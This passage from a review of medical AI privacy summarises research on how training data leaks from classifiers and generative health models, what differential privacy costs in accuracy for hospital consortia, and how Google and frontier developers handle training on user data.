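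| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

One in ten would be about 1,650 images. Knolle and colleagues attribute the trend to model capacity, but the last and largest jump, a hundredfold, came between two versions of the same transformer that differed in image resolution, and more detail gives a model more to recognise an image by. The transformer was also pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, unlike the small networks, so the table does not isolate the effect of adding parameters.

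The larger models were also much better at diagnosis on this dataset, so a hospital would have to weigh better diagnosis against greater exposure. On one of the chest X-ray datasets, exposure also rose with size, though less steeply, but the transformers did not diagnose as well as the residual networks. A hospital there would have taken on more risk without getting better diagnoses.

Knolle and colleagues connect the pattern to Vitaly Feldman's theory that when a dataset contains many unusual cases that each occur once or twice, a model must fit those cases individually to reach the best possible accuracy on new patients. If the theory holds, some trade-off between privacy and accuracy is unavoidable, especially for rare diseases.

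### Which patients are most exposed

The researchers took the 1% of records with the highest attack AUC in each dataset and checked which patient groups they came from. The table shows each group's share of these records relative to its share of all records.

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Patients on Medicaid, US public insurance for people on low incomes | 2.3 times its share |
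| Emergency department | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | 1.2 times |
| Mammograms | Findings suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.5 times |
| Mammograms | Almost entirely fatty breasts | 1.9 times |

The mammography models learned only to estimate breast density, without tumour diagnoses as labels. Images with suspicious findings still stood out, presumably because they look unusual in a screening programme where most women are healthy.

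A ratio of 2.3 means that only about 2.3% of Medicaid patients' records were among the most exposed 1% of all records. The cut-off is also relative, so in a dataset where the attack works badly, even the top 1% may be in little danger.

Small groups tended to be over-represented, but group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, by Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, reports a clearer exception, in which the rarest class of image was not the most memorized. The researchers fine-tuned medical imaging models with and without particular images and compared the models' errors on those images. They found memorization in every combination of model and dataset. How distinctive the images looked also mattered. The same greyscale change to two classes of similar rarity raised memorization in one and lowered it in the other. On a dataset with equal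 numbers in each class, the change raised the memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480.

A patient with a common disease but an odd-looking scan, perhaps because of an old machine or an implant, may be easier to recognise than one with a rare disease and an ordinary-looking scan. Hospitals therefore can't find their exposed patients by looking for the rarest diagnoses.

### Differential privacy and patients with several records

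Knolle and colleagues repeated the audit on heart tracings and mammograms with differential privacy (DP), using the single record as the privacy unit. Without DP, their models had a diagnostic AUC, used here to measure how well a model tells sick patients from healthy ones, of 0.916 for the tracings and 0.936 for classifying breast density. The patients' attack scores fell as ε fell. Many patients had several records, but in most settings no patient's score exceeded the limit that the guarantee sets for a single record. Some patients' scores exceeded that limit at ε = 1.

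Record-level DP gives a weaker guarantee to patients with more records. By the definition of DP, if δ is negligible, the attack AUC for one record can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, which is 0.73 at ε = 1. By group privacy, the limit rises to 0.88 for a patient with two records and 0.95 for one with three. The women in the mammography dataset had an average of 18.5 images each, so image-level DP guaranteed them almost no protection. The heart dataset averaged 1.2 tracings per patient. The paper's limits are tighter than these because the researchers calculated them from the actual noise. Knolle and colleagues conclude that only patient-level DP fully protects everyone.

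In a follow-up, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues tested patient-level DP against a different kind of harm, which needs no attacker. They studied what happens when a patient whose old records helped train a model returns to the hospital that uses it. They again trained 200 models per dataset on random halves of the patients, using only earlier records. They then used each patient's later records to compare the models that had trained on that patient with those that had not.

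Training on a patient's older records barely changed most predictions, but it shifted some by more than 70 percentage points towards the state of health in those records. In one collection of heart tracings, the researchers still detected the effect more than 25 years after a patient's last training record. When patients returned with a new condition, models that had trained on their older, healthier records were more likely to miss it. When patients' health had not changed, the same models looked more accurate than they were. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the experiment simulated deployment without doctors, who might have caught the errors. The researchers also split each patient's history at a point chosen to include more new conditions than a clinic would see.

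Record-level DP reduced this bias but did not remove it, even at ε = 1, while patient-level DP almost eliminated it. With patient-level DP, at most two later records in one collection of heart tracings showed a significant change at any ε from 1 to 1,000, and none did in a larger collection. Because ε = 1,000 provides no meaningful formal guarantee, the result at that setting is evidence of what the training did in practice.

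To get patient-level protection, the researchers kept only each patient's most recent record. That cut the smaller training collection from 475,512 tracings to 146,332 and the larger from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Diagnostic performance fell as ε fell, but part of the loss came from training on less data. In both studies, they tuned the training settings only at ε = 100, so models tuned separately for each ε would probably have done better.

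Parampottupadam and colleagues report a better tradeoff between privacy and accuracy for fine-tuning. At ε = 1, combining DP with LoRA reduced leakage from the most memorized class by 90% and kept accuracy usable on narrow diagnostic tasks. The protection came from the noise, not from training fewer weights. Knolle told Physics World, in *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted DP tools.

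### Models that generate health records

A classifier returns a few probabilities, so it cannot reproduce a patient's file. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same patients would be most at risk of having their data extracted from a generative model. Other researchers have tested generative health models without training hundreds of copies.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) studied a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Given only a patient's demographic details, it never flagged a sensitive diagnosis. Given the first 50 codes, with any direct sign of the condition removed, it flagged mental illness in 202 patients, and 72% of those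 flags were correct.

Much of that may be ordinary medical inference. In one case, the model suggested HIV after a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it suggested alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt revealed little about the patient except a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues propose changing a detail such as the patient's age and checking whether the prediction stays the same, since a memorized answer should depend on the exact person. Their membership test found no significant difference between 10,000 patients inside and outside the training data. But it assessed the whole group at once, and that kind of test missed the exposed patients in the *Nature* study.

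*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026) separated memorisation from inference more cleanly by comparing a model's output for patients it had trained on with its output for others. The researchers trained a 50-million-parameter model on 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. For 300 patients with depression in each group, they gave the model just enough of each patient's history to identify them and sampled 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others.

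The audit also included a second model, trained with a canary in every record, a random label of A or B at the end. Because the labels were random, the model could predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. It separated the two labels with an AUC of 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, and few patients' labels stood out strongly. A third model, deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, reached 1.000, which shows that the test can detect strong memorization.

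Results for models trained on doctors' notes are much worse. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model, on 378,035 notes that still contained names. The notes came from 26,948 patients of small family practices, an average of 14 per patient. The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient.

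Age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children were not enough to recover sensitive diagnoses better than chance, but the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, date of the latest visit, doctor and practice) were. With these, 95.9% of the notes the model generated contained text copied from the patient's real notes. The generated notes also distinguished patients who had had an abortion from those who had not (AUC 0.91), and patients with HIV from those without (AUC 0.82). A receptionist, a relative or anyone else who sees the reminder would know enough to try this.

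Raw counts of copied text overstate the harm, since 36% of the copied tokens were template phrases such as "negative for chest pain". To find an upper bound on harm, the study used training data in which every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis, so these conditions appeared far more often than they would in a typical practice. To rule out guesses based on age or sex, the researchers compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes.

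Several differences could explain why this model leaked so much more than the one Stibbe and colleagues tested. It has about 180 times as many parameters, and doctors often copy old text into new notes, so a patient's details appear repeatedly. Names and visit dates also let an attacker ask precisely about one person, which de-identified codes do not.

Later fine-tuning would not reliably remove such text. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Meditron-7B, a medical language model, still reproduced about 70% of the passages that the original had memorized word for word from medical guidelines and abstracts. Removing names and dates before training would make the prompt that worked for Ronaghi and colleagues ineffective, and is probably the cheapest precaution a hospital can take. It would not stop the attacks on the classifiers, because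 those attacks identify a patient from the X-ray or heart tracing itself.

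## Accuracy costs reported by medical consortia

Differential privacy (DP) limits attacks that single out patients, but in Knolle and colleagues' audits it also made models worse at diagnosis. Hospitals considering DP need to know how large that loss is and whether training with other hospitals reduces it. Few studies have tested this in real collaborations. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 612 studies of federated learning in healthcare, of which only 5.2% involved real-life applications.

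### Real hospitals

Federated training without DP can come close to the performance of pooled training. *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification* (Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study of brain-tumour scans from ten institutions, in which federated models reached about 99% of the performance of a model trained on the pooled scans. It also describes the Personal Health Train, a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trains models to outline tumours. The network's server averages the hospitals' models inside a protected environment, which hides each hospital's model without adding noise. This does not reduce accuracy, but it also does not limit what the finished model memorizes.

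Three French hospitals, in Toulouse, Reims and Suresnes, used DP only to compute statistics. *Federated Analysis With Differential Privacy in Oncology Research* (Ryffel, Créquit and colleagues, 2025) compared the treatment of 149 lung-cancer patients before and after the first wave of COVID-19. The records stayed in the hospitals. Researchers sent queries through DataSHIELD, a program that returns only summary results, and each hospital added random noise to its results before sending them. The team set ε to 5 for most results.

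| Result | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given chemotherapy with immunotherapy, after the first wave | 33 | 35 |
| Patients whose cancer progressed, after the first wave | 55 | 55 |
| Average length of first treatment, before the first wave (days) | 180 | 190 |
| Average length of first treatment, after the first wave (days) | 255 | 287 |
| Average length of first treatment, all patients (days) | 217 | 199 |

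The noise changed the averages but hardly changed the counts. One patient changes a count by one, whereas a patient treated for 800 days longer than the others raises the average of a 25-person group by 32 days, and the noise has to be large enough to hide that. The noisy averages are also inconsistent, because the two periods had almost equal numbers of patients. Their averages of 190 and 287 days imply an overall average of about 238 days, but the noisy overall average was 199.

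Statistical tests needed far more privacy budget. The team set ε to 60 for the test that compared treatment lengths, and the p-value still moved from 0.09 to 0.051, close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. In the type of DP the team used, the ε values of successive queries on the same patients add up. The values listed just for comparing the two periods total 155, which guarantees almost no privacy.

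Ryffel and colleagues first tried values closer to 1, but the results were unusable. They estimate that the most demanding calculations would need about a thousand patients per hospital, and they had 50. They ran the study's main analyses, which adjusted for the type of treatment, without differential privacy (DP). The study shows that hospitals can connect such a system and get usable counts from it, but it does not show how much accuracy a model trained the same way would lose with DP.

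### Thirteen cities on one computer

Rahman and colleagues trained a small network to predict who had HIV from survey answers, so that clinics could offer tests to those at highest risk first. The data came from Sialon-II, which surveyed men who have sex with men in 13 European cities and tested them for HIV. The researchers treated each city as one participant in a federation. The cities differ in size, HIV rates and behaviour, as real hospitals would, but the whole federation ran on a single machine.

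The researchers discarded many HIV-negative people to balance the training data. That left 1,427 people, about 110 per city but only 59 in Bucharest. Each city ran DP-SGD on its own data, so a person's protection depended on the size of their city's dataset. The table gives the ε of the least protected city and the model's diagnostic AUC.

| Training | ε | Diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each city alone | no DP | 0.565 |
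| Federated | no DP | 0.628 |
| Federated with DP | 93 | 0.650 |
| Federated with DP | 22 | 0.629 |
| Federated with DP | 8 | 0.553 |
| Federated with DP | 4 | 0.524 |
| Pooled data, logistic regression (a simpler model) | no DP | 0.692 |

Joining the federation raised the AUC by about 0.06, but at ε = 8 the federated model was no better than models the cities trained alone. The model at ε = 93 did slightly better than the one without DP because gradient clipping happened to help. With clipping and no noise, the AUC was 0.651. An ε of 22 or more rules out almost no attacks, so no setting in the study gave both useful accuracy and a meaningful guarantee.

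The high ε came mostly from cities with few participants. In Bucharest, each person had a 50% chance of being included in any given training step. At the noise level that gave ε = 93 for 59 people, a city with 1,000 people would have had an ε of about 20, and one with 10,000 about 5. Adding more cities of the same size would not help, because each city adds its own noise to protect its own participants. Merging the 13 cities into two groups cut ε from 93 to 26, but the AUC fell from 0.648 to 0.611.

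Two of the team's findings suggest caution about other reports. The noise settings were meant to give an ε between about 1 and 8, but a separate calculation for each city gave 22 to 224, and many papers report only a target or a noise setting. In the first version of the paper, every private model performed close to chance, and the team blamed the small cities. The cause was a learning rate 40 times too low, and correcting it raised the AUC from 0.534 to 0.650 at the same ε. Severe accuracy losses attributed to DP in other reports may therefore come only from untuned training.

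The model would be of modest use to a clinic. At ε = 93, testing the 30% of people it ranked most at risk would find 48% of infections, compared with 30% for testing people at random and 57% for the model trained on pooled data. Rahman and colleagues also ran a simple membership inference attack, which had an AUC of 0.559 without DP and 0.485 with it. They call the attack weak, and its AUC is an average over everyone. A similar average hid the exposed patients in Knolle and colleagues' study.

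### Artificial hospitals

Most studies simulate the hospitals by dividing one public dataset among several participants. Researchers can give the participants unequal shares of each disease, but all the images come from the same source, so they lack the differences in scanners, patients and labelling found between real hospitals.

Makhanov and colleagues split 15,847 breast ultrasound images among eight simulated hospitals and trained seven types of network. Without DP, the best federated model distinguished normal from abnormal images with 98.5% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for pooled training. With DP, the best accuracy was 85.8% for normal versus abnormal, 68.4% for benign versus malignant, and 54.8% for classifying images as normal, benign or malignant.

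Even the 85.8% may overstate what the private models learned. When the researchers varied the noise and clipping for one network, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 85%, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.78. A model that labelled every image abnormal would get almost exactly these figures if 84% of the test images were abnormal. The paper reports that 67% of the dataset is abnormal, but an accuracy of 84% and an F1 score of 0.78 cannot occur together at that share. The test set was therefore probably more imbalanced than the paper reports, and the best private model may have done only slightly better than one that gives every image the same label.

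The ε for these results is also unclear. The abstract puts it below 1, while a table in the paper gives about 270 for the same setting. The paper's formula adds noise to the average of 32 gradients, whereas standard DP-SGD adds it to their sum. If the software followed the formula, the noise was 32 times as strong as assumed in the estimate of 270, and the true ε is much lower. Since neither figure is reliable, the study cannot show how much accuracy is lost at a given ε.

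Lakshmi Vasanthi, Sree Darshne and colleagues (2026), in *A federated multimodal deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI*, divided 5,712 brain scans among five simulated hospitals. A model trained on the pooled data was 98.9% accurate, and one trained by federated learning without protection was 95.9% accurate. Accuracy fell to 94.0% with secure aggregation, 92.9% with differential privacy, and 93.0% with both.

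The secure aggregation result shows how uncertain these figures are. The masks cancel when the coordinator adds the updates, so the protocol should leave accuracy unchanged. When Rahman and colleagues tested such masking, the masked total matched the ordinary one to within 0.0000004. The 1.9-point drop with secure aggregation, or 22 of the 1,143 test images, must therefore come from chance or a software fault. The drop with DP was not much larger, at 34 images. Each setting had only one training run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of DP from ordinary variation.

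The brain-scan paper also reports "leakage scores" of 1.0 without protection, 0.6 with secure aggregation, 0.4 with DP and 0.2 with both. The researchers assigned these scores in their program as relative rankings and, according to the paper, did not run full reconstruction attacks to measure leakage. The charts of the trade-off between accuracy and privacy come from formulas, with leakage set to 1 divided by the privacy budget. The paper leaves a blank where it should state the value of ε.

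Neither study trained a model on one artificial hospital's data alone, so neither can show what a hospital would gain by joining.

### The cost of DP on large collections of scans

Studies that pool images in one place and train on them with DP-SGD give better evidence on accuracy. They leave out the difficulties of federation, but they include far more patients.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a network on 193,311 chest X-rays from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, to recognise eight findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They trained another to detect pancreatic cancer in CT scans of 1,625 patients from a Munich hospital.

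| ε | Chest X-rays, diagnostic AUC | Pancreatic CT, diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No DP | 0.897 | 0.997 |
| About 8 | 0.874 | 0.993 |
| About 1 | 0.850 | 0.956 |
| 0.29 | 0.831 | 0.868 |

These losses are much smaller than in the HIV study, but the privacy guarantees in the two columns are not equivalent. The CT guarantee covers a whole patient, since each had one scan. The X-ray guarantee covers one image, and the patients had an average of 4.3 images each. By group privacy, the ε for a patient with four X-rays is about 1.2 when the stated value is 0.29, and about 32 when it is 7.89. The CT study also set δ to 0.001 with 975 training patients, which on the most pessimistic reading allows about one patient's data to be exposed.

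In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues found much larger losses on small datasets. They trained on RadImageNet, a large set of radiology images; HAM10000, a set of 10,015 photographs of skin lesions; and a small set of liver scans. They scored classification on the first two on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For the liver scans, they measured the overlap between the area the model outlined and the true organ or tumour, also out of 100.

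| Dataset | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 71.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 |
| Skin lesions | 51.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| Liver outline | 91.6 | 74.7 | 42.8 |
| Liver tumour outline | 28.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

At ε = 8, the model still found the liver but missed almost all of the tumour, the part a surgeon needs. Tumours are small and vary in shape, so the noise easily obscures the gradients that carry information about them.

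### Why dataset size and pretraining change the cost

In a small dataset, each record enters a larger share of the training steps, so training leaks more about it and needs more noise for the same ε. In the skin-lesion experiment, each step used about 2,000 of fewer than 10,015 training images, so every image took part in at least a fifth of the steps. In the Aachen study, each X-ray had a 0.08% chance of entering each step. Dataset size is not the only factor. The network trained on pancreatic scans from 975 patients lost almost no accuracy at ε = 8, probably because the task was easy, as it made hardly any errors without DP.

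Pretraining also affects accuracy a great deal, because a network that already recognises ribs, hearts and fluid has less to learn during noisy training. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on five collections of chest X-rays in *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*. They trained the same 49-million-parameter network from three sets of starting weights: ImageNet weights, learned from labelled everyday photographs; DINOv3 weights, learned from unlabelled photographs; and MIMIC-CXR weights, learned from public chest X-rays labelled with the same five findings. The table shows diagnostic AUC with ε below 1.

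| Dataset | Training images | No DP | Pretrained on X-rays | Pretrained with DINOv3 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 0.928 | 0.894 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 86,524 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.631 | 0.610 |
| PadChest | 88,480 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| CheXpert | 128,355 | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.680 |
| Aachen (UKA-CXR) | 153,537 | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.791 | 0.741 |

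Differential privacy lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 in models pretrained on X-rays and by 0.14 to 0.21 in models pretrained on ImageNet. The choice of pretraining data mattered more than ε. Raising ε from below 1 to between 3 and 10 recovered at most 0.02 of AUC in the models pretrained on X-rays.

The benefit comes from pretraining on other patients' data, here the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, which the privacy guarantee does not cover. The same is true of pretraining data for language models. Ziller and colleagues trained from scratch partly for this reason, arguing that pretraining on private medical data could leak that data instead. A hospital can avoid the problem by pretraining on images that are already public, but many diseases have no public image collection.

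The 2026 study also tested whether pooling data, as a consortium might, would help. The researchers trained a model on the combined training images from all five collections, 471,896 in total, and tested it on each collection. Without DP, the combined model equalled or beat the separate ones on every collection. With ε below 1 and X-ray pretraining, it was worse on four and about equal on the fifth. On the Aachen images, the AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.820. Combining hospitals gives DP more records to hide each patient among, but it also makes the training data more varied, and here the added variety seems to have outweighed that benefit.

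### Effects on patient groups

In the Aachen results, DP reduced AUC less for the smallest age group than for a much larger one. Patients under 30 accounted for only 4,279 of the 153,502 training images, and their AUC fell by 0.05 at ε = 0.29, from 0.916 to 0.865. For patients aged 80 or over, with about five times as many images, it fell by 0.07, from 0.882 to 0.813. This differs from earlier work, which suggested that small groups lose most from DP because the noise obscures the few records they contribute.

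Difficulty explained the losses better than group size did. Findings that the network recognised poorly without DP tended to lose the most, while the number of images of a finding had almost no connection with its loss. At ε = 7.89, the AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because these patients have fewer other illnesses and hold the right position more easily.

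Results were less reassuring on the smaller CT dataset, where at ε = 0.29 the network's accuracy was about 9 percentage points higher for the youngest quarter of patients than for the others, and nearly 10 points lower for the third quarter by age. Without DP, these gaps were about one point or less. A hospital with a thousand patients should therefore check accuracy for each age group before using a strict ε.

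Pretraining also affected these gaps. On PadChest, the network without DP detected disease about equally often in younger and older patients (a gap of 0.1 percentage points). With DP, the gap grew to between 14 and 20 points after DINOv3 pretraining but stayed below 1 point after X-ray pretraining. Differences between men and women were mostly small. Some of the age figures are uncertain because VinDr-CXR has only 69 test images from patients over 70.

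### Very large values of ε

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals have an option between a strict guarantee and no protection. When they trained models with ε of a billion or more, the loss in performance almost disappeared. The skin-lesion model scored 52.0 at an ε of one billion, compared with 51.7 without DP. They then tested an attack by a dishonest coordinator who could redesign the network and make each participant train on one image at a time. The attack recovered nearly every image without DP, using the division described earlier for linear layers, but recovered none with DP at these values.

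So little noise can stop this attack because the gradient value on each weight is even smaller. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels and the gradient, clipped to length $C$, is spread evenly over one weight per pixel. The value on each weight is then about $C/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 0.0045 × $C$. In the skin-lesion experiment, the noise on each weight was about 0.02 × $C$, more than four times as large, so the recovered picture would be mostly noise.

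An attacker who already has the image faces a much easier task. They can compare the expected gradient with the observed one across all 50,000 weights. The signal has length $C$ and the noise in that direction is still only 0.02 × $C$, so the image is easy to detect. The noise that prevents reconstruction therefore does little to prevent membership inference, which is the attack Knolle and colleagues used on medical classifiers.

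Ziller and colleagues accept this limit because they consider reconstruction the greater worry for patients. They say that better attacks might come closer to the theoretical ceiling, which is 100% at these values of ε. For example, an attacker who could recognise the same image's gradients over many steps and average them would face less noise. They conclude that a very weak guarantee is still better than none, but a hospital could not use it to promise patients that nobody can tell whether their data trained the model.

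### From diagnosis to language models

The table puts the studies that used DP side by side. Where a study tested several settings, it shows one that makes comparison easier.

| Study | Participants | Federation | ε and what it covers | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryffel and colleagues | 3 hospitals | Real; statistics only | 5 per result; one patient | 255 days' average treatment | 287 days |
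| Rahman and colleagues | 13 cities | Simulated with real city data | 8; one person | AUC 0.628 | AUC 0.553 |
| Makhanov and colleagues | 8 artificial hospitals | Simulated | Unclear; one image | 88.3% correct, benign or malignant | 68.4% correct |
| Lakshmi Vasanthi and colleagues | 5 artificial hospitals | Simulated | Not given | 95.9% correct | 92.9% correct |
| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2024 | One pool | None | 7.89; one X-ray | AUC 0.897 | AUC 0.874 |
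| Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, 2026 | One pool (Aachen data) | None | Below 1; one X-ray | AUC 0.888 | AUC 0.844 |
| Ziller and colleagues | One pool (skin lesions) | None | 8; one image | Score 51.7 | Score 37.5 |

None of these models writes text, so their results apply better to some uses of a language model than to others. Sorting notes by diagnosis is similar to sorting X-rays. The model has already learned the language from public text, as the X-ray networks learned anatomy from public scans, and it only has to choose among a few categories that each occur in thousands of records. The small losses in the chest X-ray studies are therefore a reasonable guide to that task. Noor and colleagues' experiments, in which Gemma 2 lost six or seven points when classifying news topics and sentence pairs, also support this.

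The losses in the table probably understate how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using DP to train a model that answers open questions from its notes. A model that summarises medical knowledge may need to state facts that appear in only one or two records, which a chest X-ray classifier never has to do. It can also invent details, which a classifier cannot, so diagnostic AUC does not capture this kind of error.

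The networks were also far smaller than language models. The largest, in the breast ultrasound study, had about 144 million weights, so training all the weights of a billion-parameter model at the same settings would add noise with a norm about 2.6 times as large. In the Aachen data, though, the larger network lost less accuracy. A 49-million-parameter network lost 0.044 of AUC with ε below 1, while a 4.9-million-parameter network lost 0.066 at ε = 0.29. The comparison is rough because the two had different lists of findings, but both were pretrained on chest X-rays. A language model with good pretraining and a small number of trainable LoRA weights may likewise lose less than its size suggests.

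The result on very large ε is the hardest to transfer to text. It depends on the attacker having to recover tens of thousands of pixel values, each of which could be almost anything. Text attacks such as DAGER only have to test known tokens, which is closer to recognising a known image than to reconstructing an unknown one. The small amount of noise that protects a scan might therefore not protect a clinical note.

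## Deployed systems and frontier models trained on sensitive data

Google combines federated learning and differential privacy in Gboard, its Android keyboard. The keyboard's language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. They learn from what people type, which can include passwords and diagnoses. Developers of the largest chatbots also train on private conversations but rely on other safeguards.

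### Google's keyboard models

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 million to 6.4 million parameters, each trained for one language and region. In every round, at least 6,500 phones each train a copy of the model on their own text and send back a clipped update. The server adds noise when it updates the shared model. The privacy unit is the user's device, so the guarantee covers everything one phone contributes over the whole run.

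By February 2024, Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models trained with differential privacy (DP), and it required DP for every new one trained on user data. Xu and Zhang (2024) reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that the models' ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under the strongest guarantee, one phone's data can raise the probability of any result less than threefold, while the weakest allows an almost 900,000-fold increase. Google used secure aggregation for only two of the models, Spanish in Spain and English in the United States. For the others, users had to trust Google's server not to inspect their updates.

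Phones join a round only while they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so the server cannot sample them at random, which the usual privacy accounting for DP-SGD requires. Google uses a different algorithm, DP-FTRL, which adds noise to running totals of the updates. In its simplest form, the server keeps a noisy total for each round and for each successive block of two rounds, four rounds, and so on. The running total after seven rounds then combines three noisy totals (rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7) instead of seven.

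The reduction in noise grows with the length of the run. Over 2,048 rounds, a running total needs at most 11 blocks. A phone that takes part once contributes to 12 blocks, so each block needs about 3.5 times (√12) as much noise as a single round would. The noise in a running total is at most √(12 × 11), or about 11.5 times that of one round. With separate noise in every round, it would reach √2,048, or about 45 times that of one round.

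The guarantee weakens each time a phone takes part again, which is why Google needs so many users. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, each phone takes part about once every 150 rounds, or about 20 times in a run of 3,000. For Brazilian Portuguese, Google used 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds and let no phone join more than twice, so at least 12 million phones took part. That model has an ε of 0.994. The Spanish model for Spain, with a population of about four million phones, has a weaker guarantee, with an ε of 3.42.

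Larger rounds also hide each phone's contribution better without lowering accuracy. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones at a noise multiplier of 7. The average update had the same amount of noise in both, and accuracy was roughly the same. But in the larger rounds, the noise was 13 times as large relative to what one phone could contribute.

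The models' small size also helps. At the same settings, the total noise in a billion-parameter model would be about 20 times as large as in the smallest Gboard model, and each phone would have to download, train and upload a model of several gigabytes. A keyboard mostly needs common phrases, which thousands of users type, so it loses little when DP prevents it from learning rare facts. In live tests, the private models performed about as well as earlier neural models trained without DP.

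### Training on encrypted uploads

Google has since changed the system so that the text itself leaves the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes phones that encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a server's processor. The server's owner cannot read their contents, and outsiders can verify what software runs in them.

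Before uploading data, a phone checks a public log for the exact programs that Google may run on it. A separate service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Anyone can read the published code and check that it adds the stated noise. Under the old system, users could not verify what happened on Google's servers.

Because all the data is in one place, the program can also schedule each phone's turns as far apart as possible. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds.

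| | Phones calculate the updates | Protected servers calculate the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds that any phone joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between one phone's turns | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier needed for the same guarantee | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system also reached more people. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days, because many phones never received a task or lost their connection partway through. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

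Daly and colleagues tested an English model on groups of 3.5 million phones. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed the same as with the existing model. The privacy budget, stated as ρ, a measure used for Gaussian noise, fell to a third, from 0.641 to 0.215. With this noise, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular phone took part can reach an AUC of at most Φ(√ρ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, so the limit fell from 0.79 to 0.68. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard conversion gives an ε of 8.3 for the old model and 4.7 for the new one, so cutting ρ to a third cut ε by less than half.

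Users now have to trust the chipmakers, AMD and Intel, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses. The hardware also ensures only that the published program runs, so if the program's author made a mistake in how it adds noise, an outsider would have to find it in the code.

A hospital consortium could use the same design to match the records of patients who attend several hospitals. The matching program would run inside protected hardware without showing the records to anyone, which would make a patient-level guarantee possible. But the design does not reduce the noise needed when there are few patients, and Google has so far used it only for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma.

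### What frontier developers train on

Most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). OpenAI's terms are typical. OpenAI states in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may train on content from individuals' accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, which can include prompts, responses, images and files. Users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans must opt out themselves, and opting out covers only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

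A user who has opted out of training can still accidentally allow OpenAI to train on a whole conversation by rating a response with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Codex has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it.

Anthropic adopted similar rules in 2025. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the Free, Pro and Max plans, including coding sessions from those accounts, and presents the change as giving users a choice. The company keeps participants' data for up to five years. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, since Anthropic had previously trained only on the chats of people who switched the setting on. Wheeler's description is more informative because many users never change a default.

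Google and Meta also train on consumer data. Google uses conversations with its Gemini app unless the user turns off activity saving, and in 2025 it began using a sample of uploaded files too. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on public posts and comments by adults in the EU and on their conversations with its assistant. Users could object through a form, and Meta excluded private messages between friends and family.

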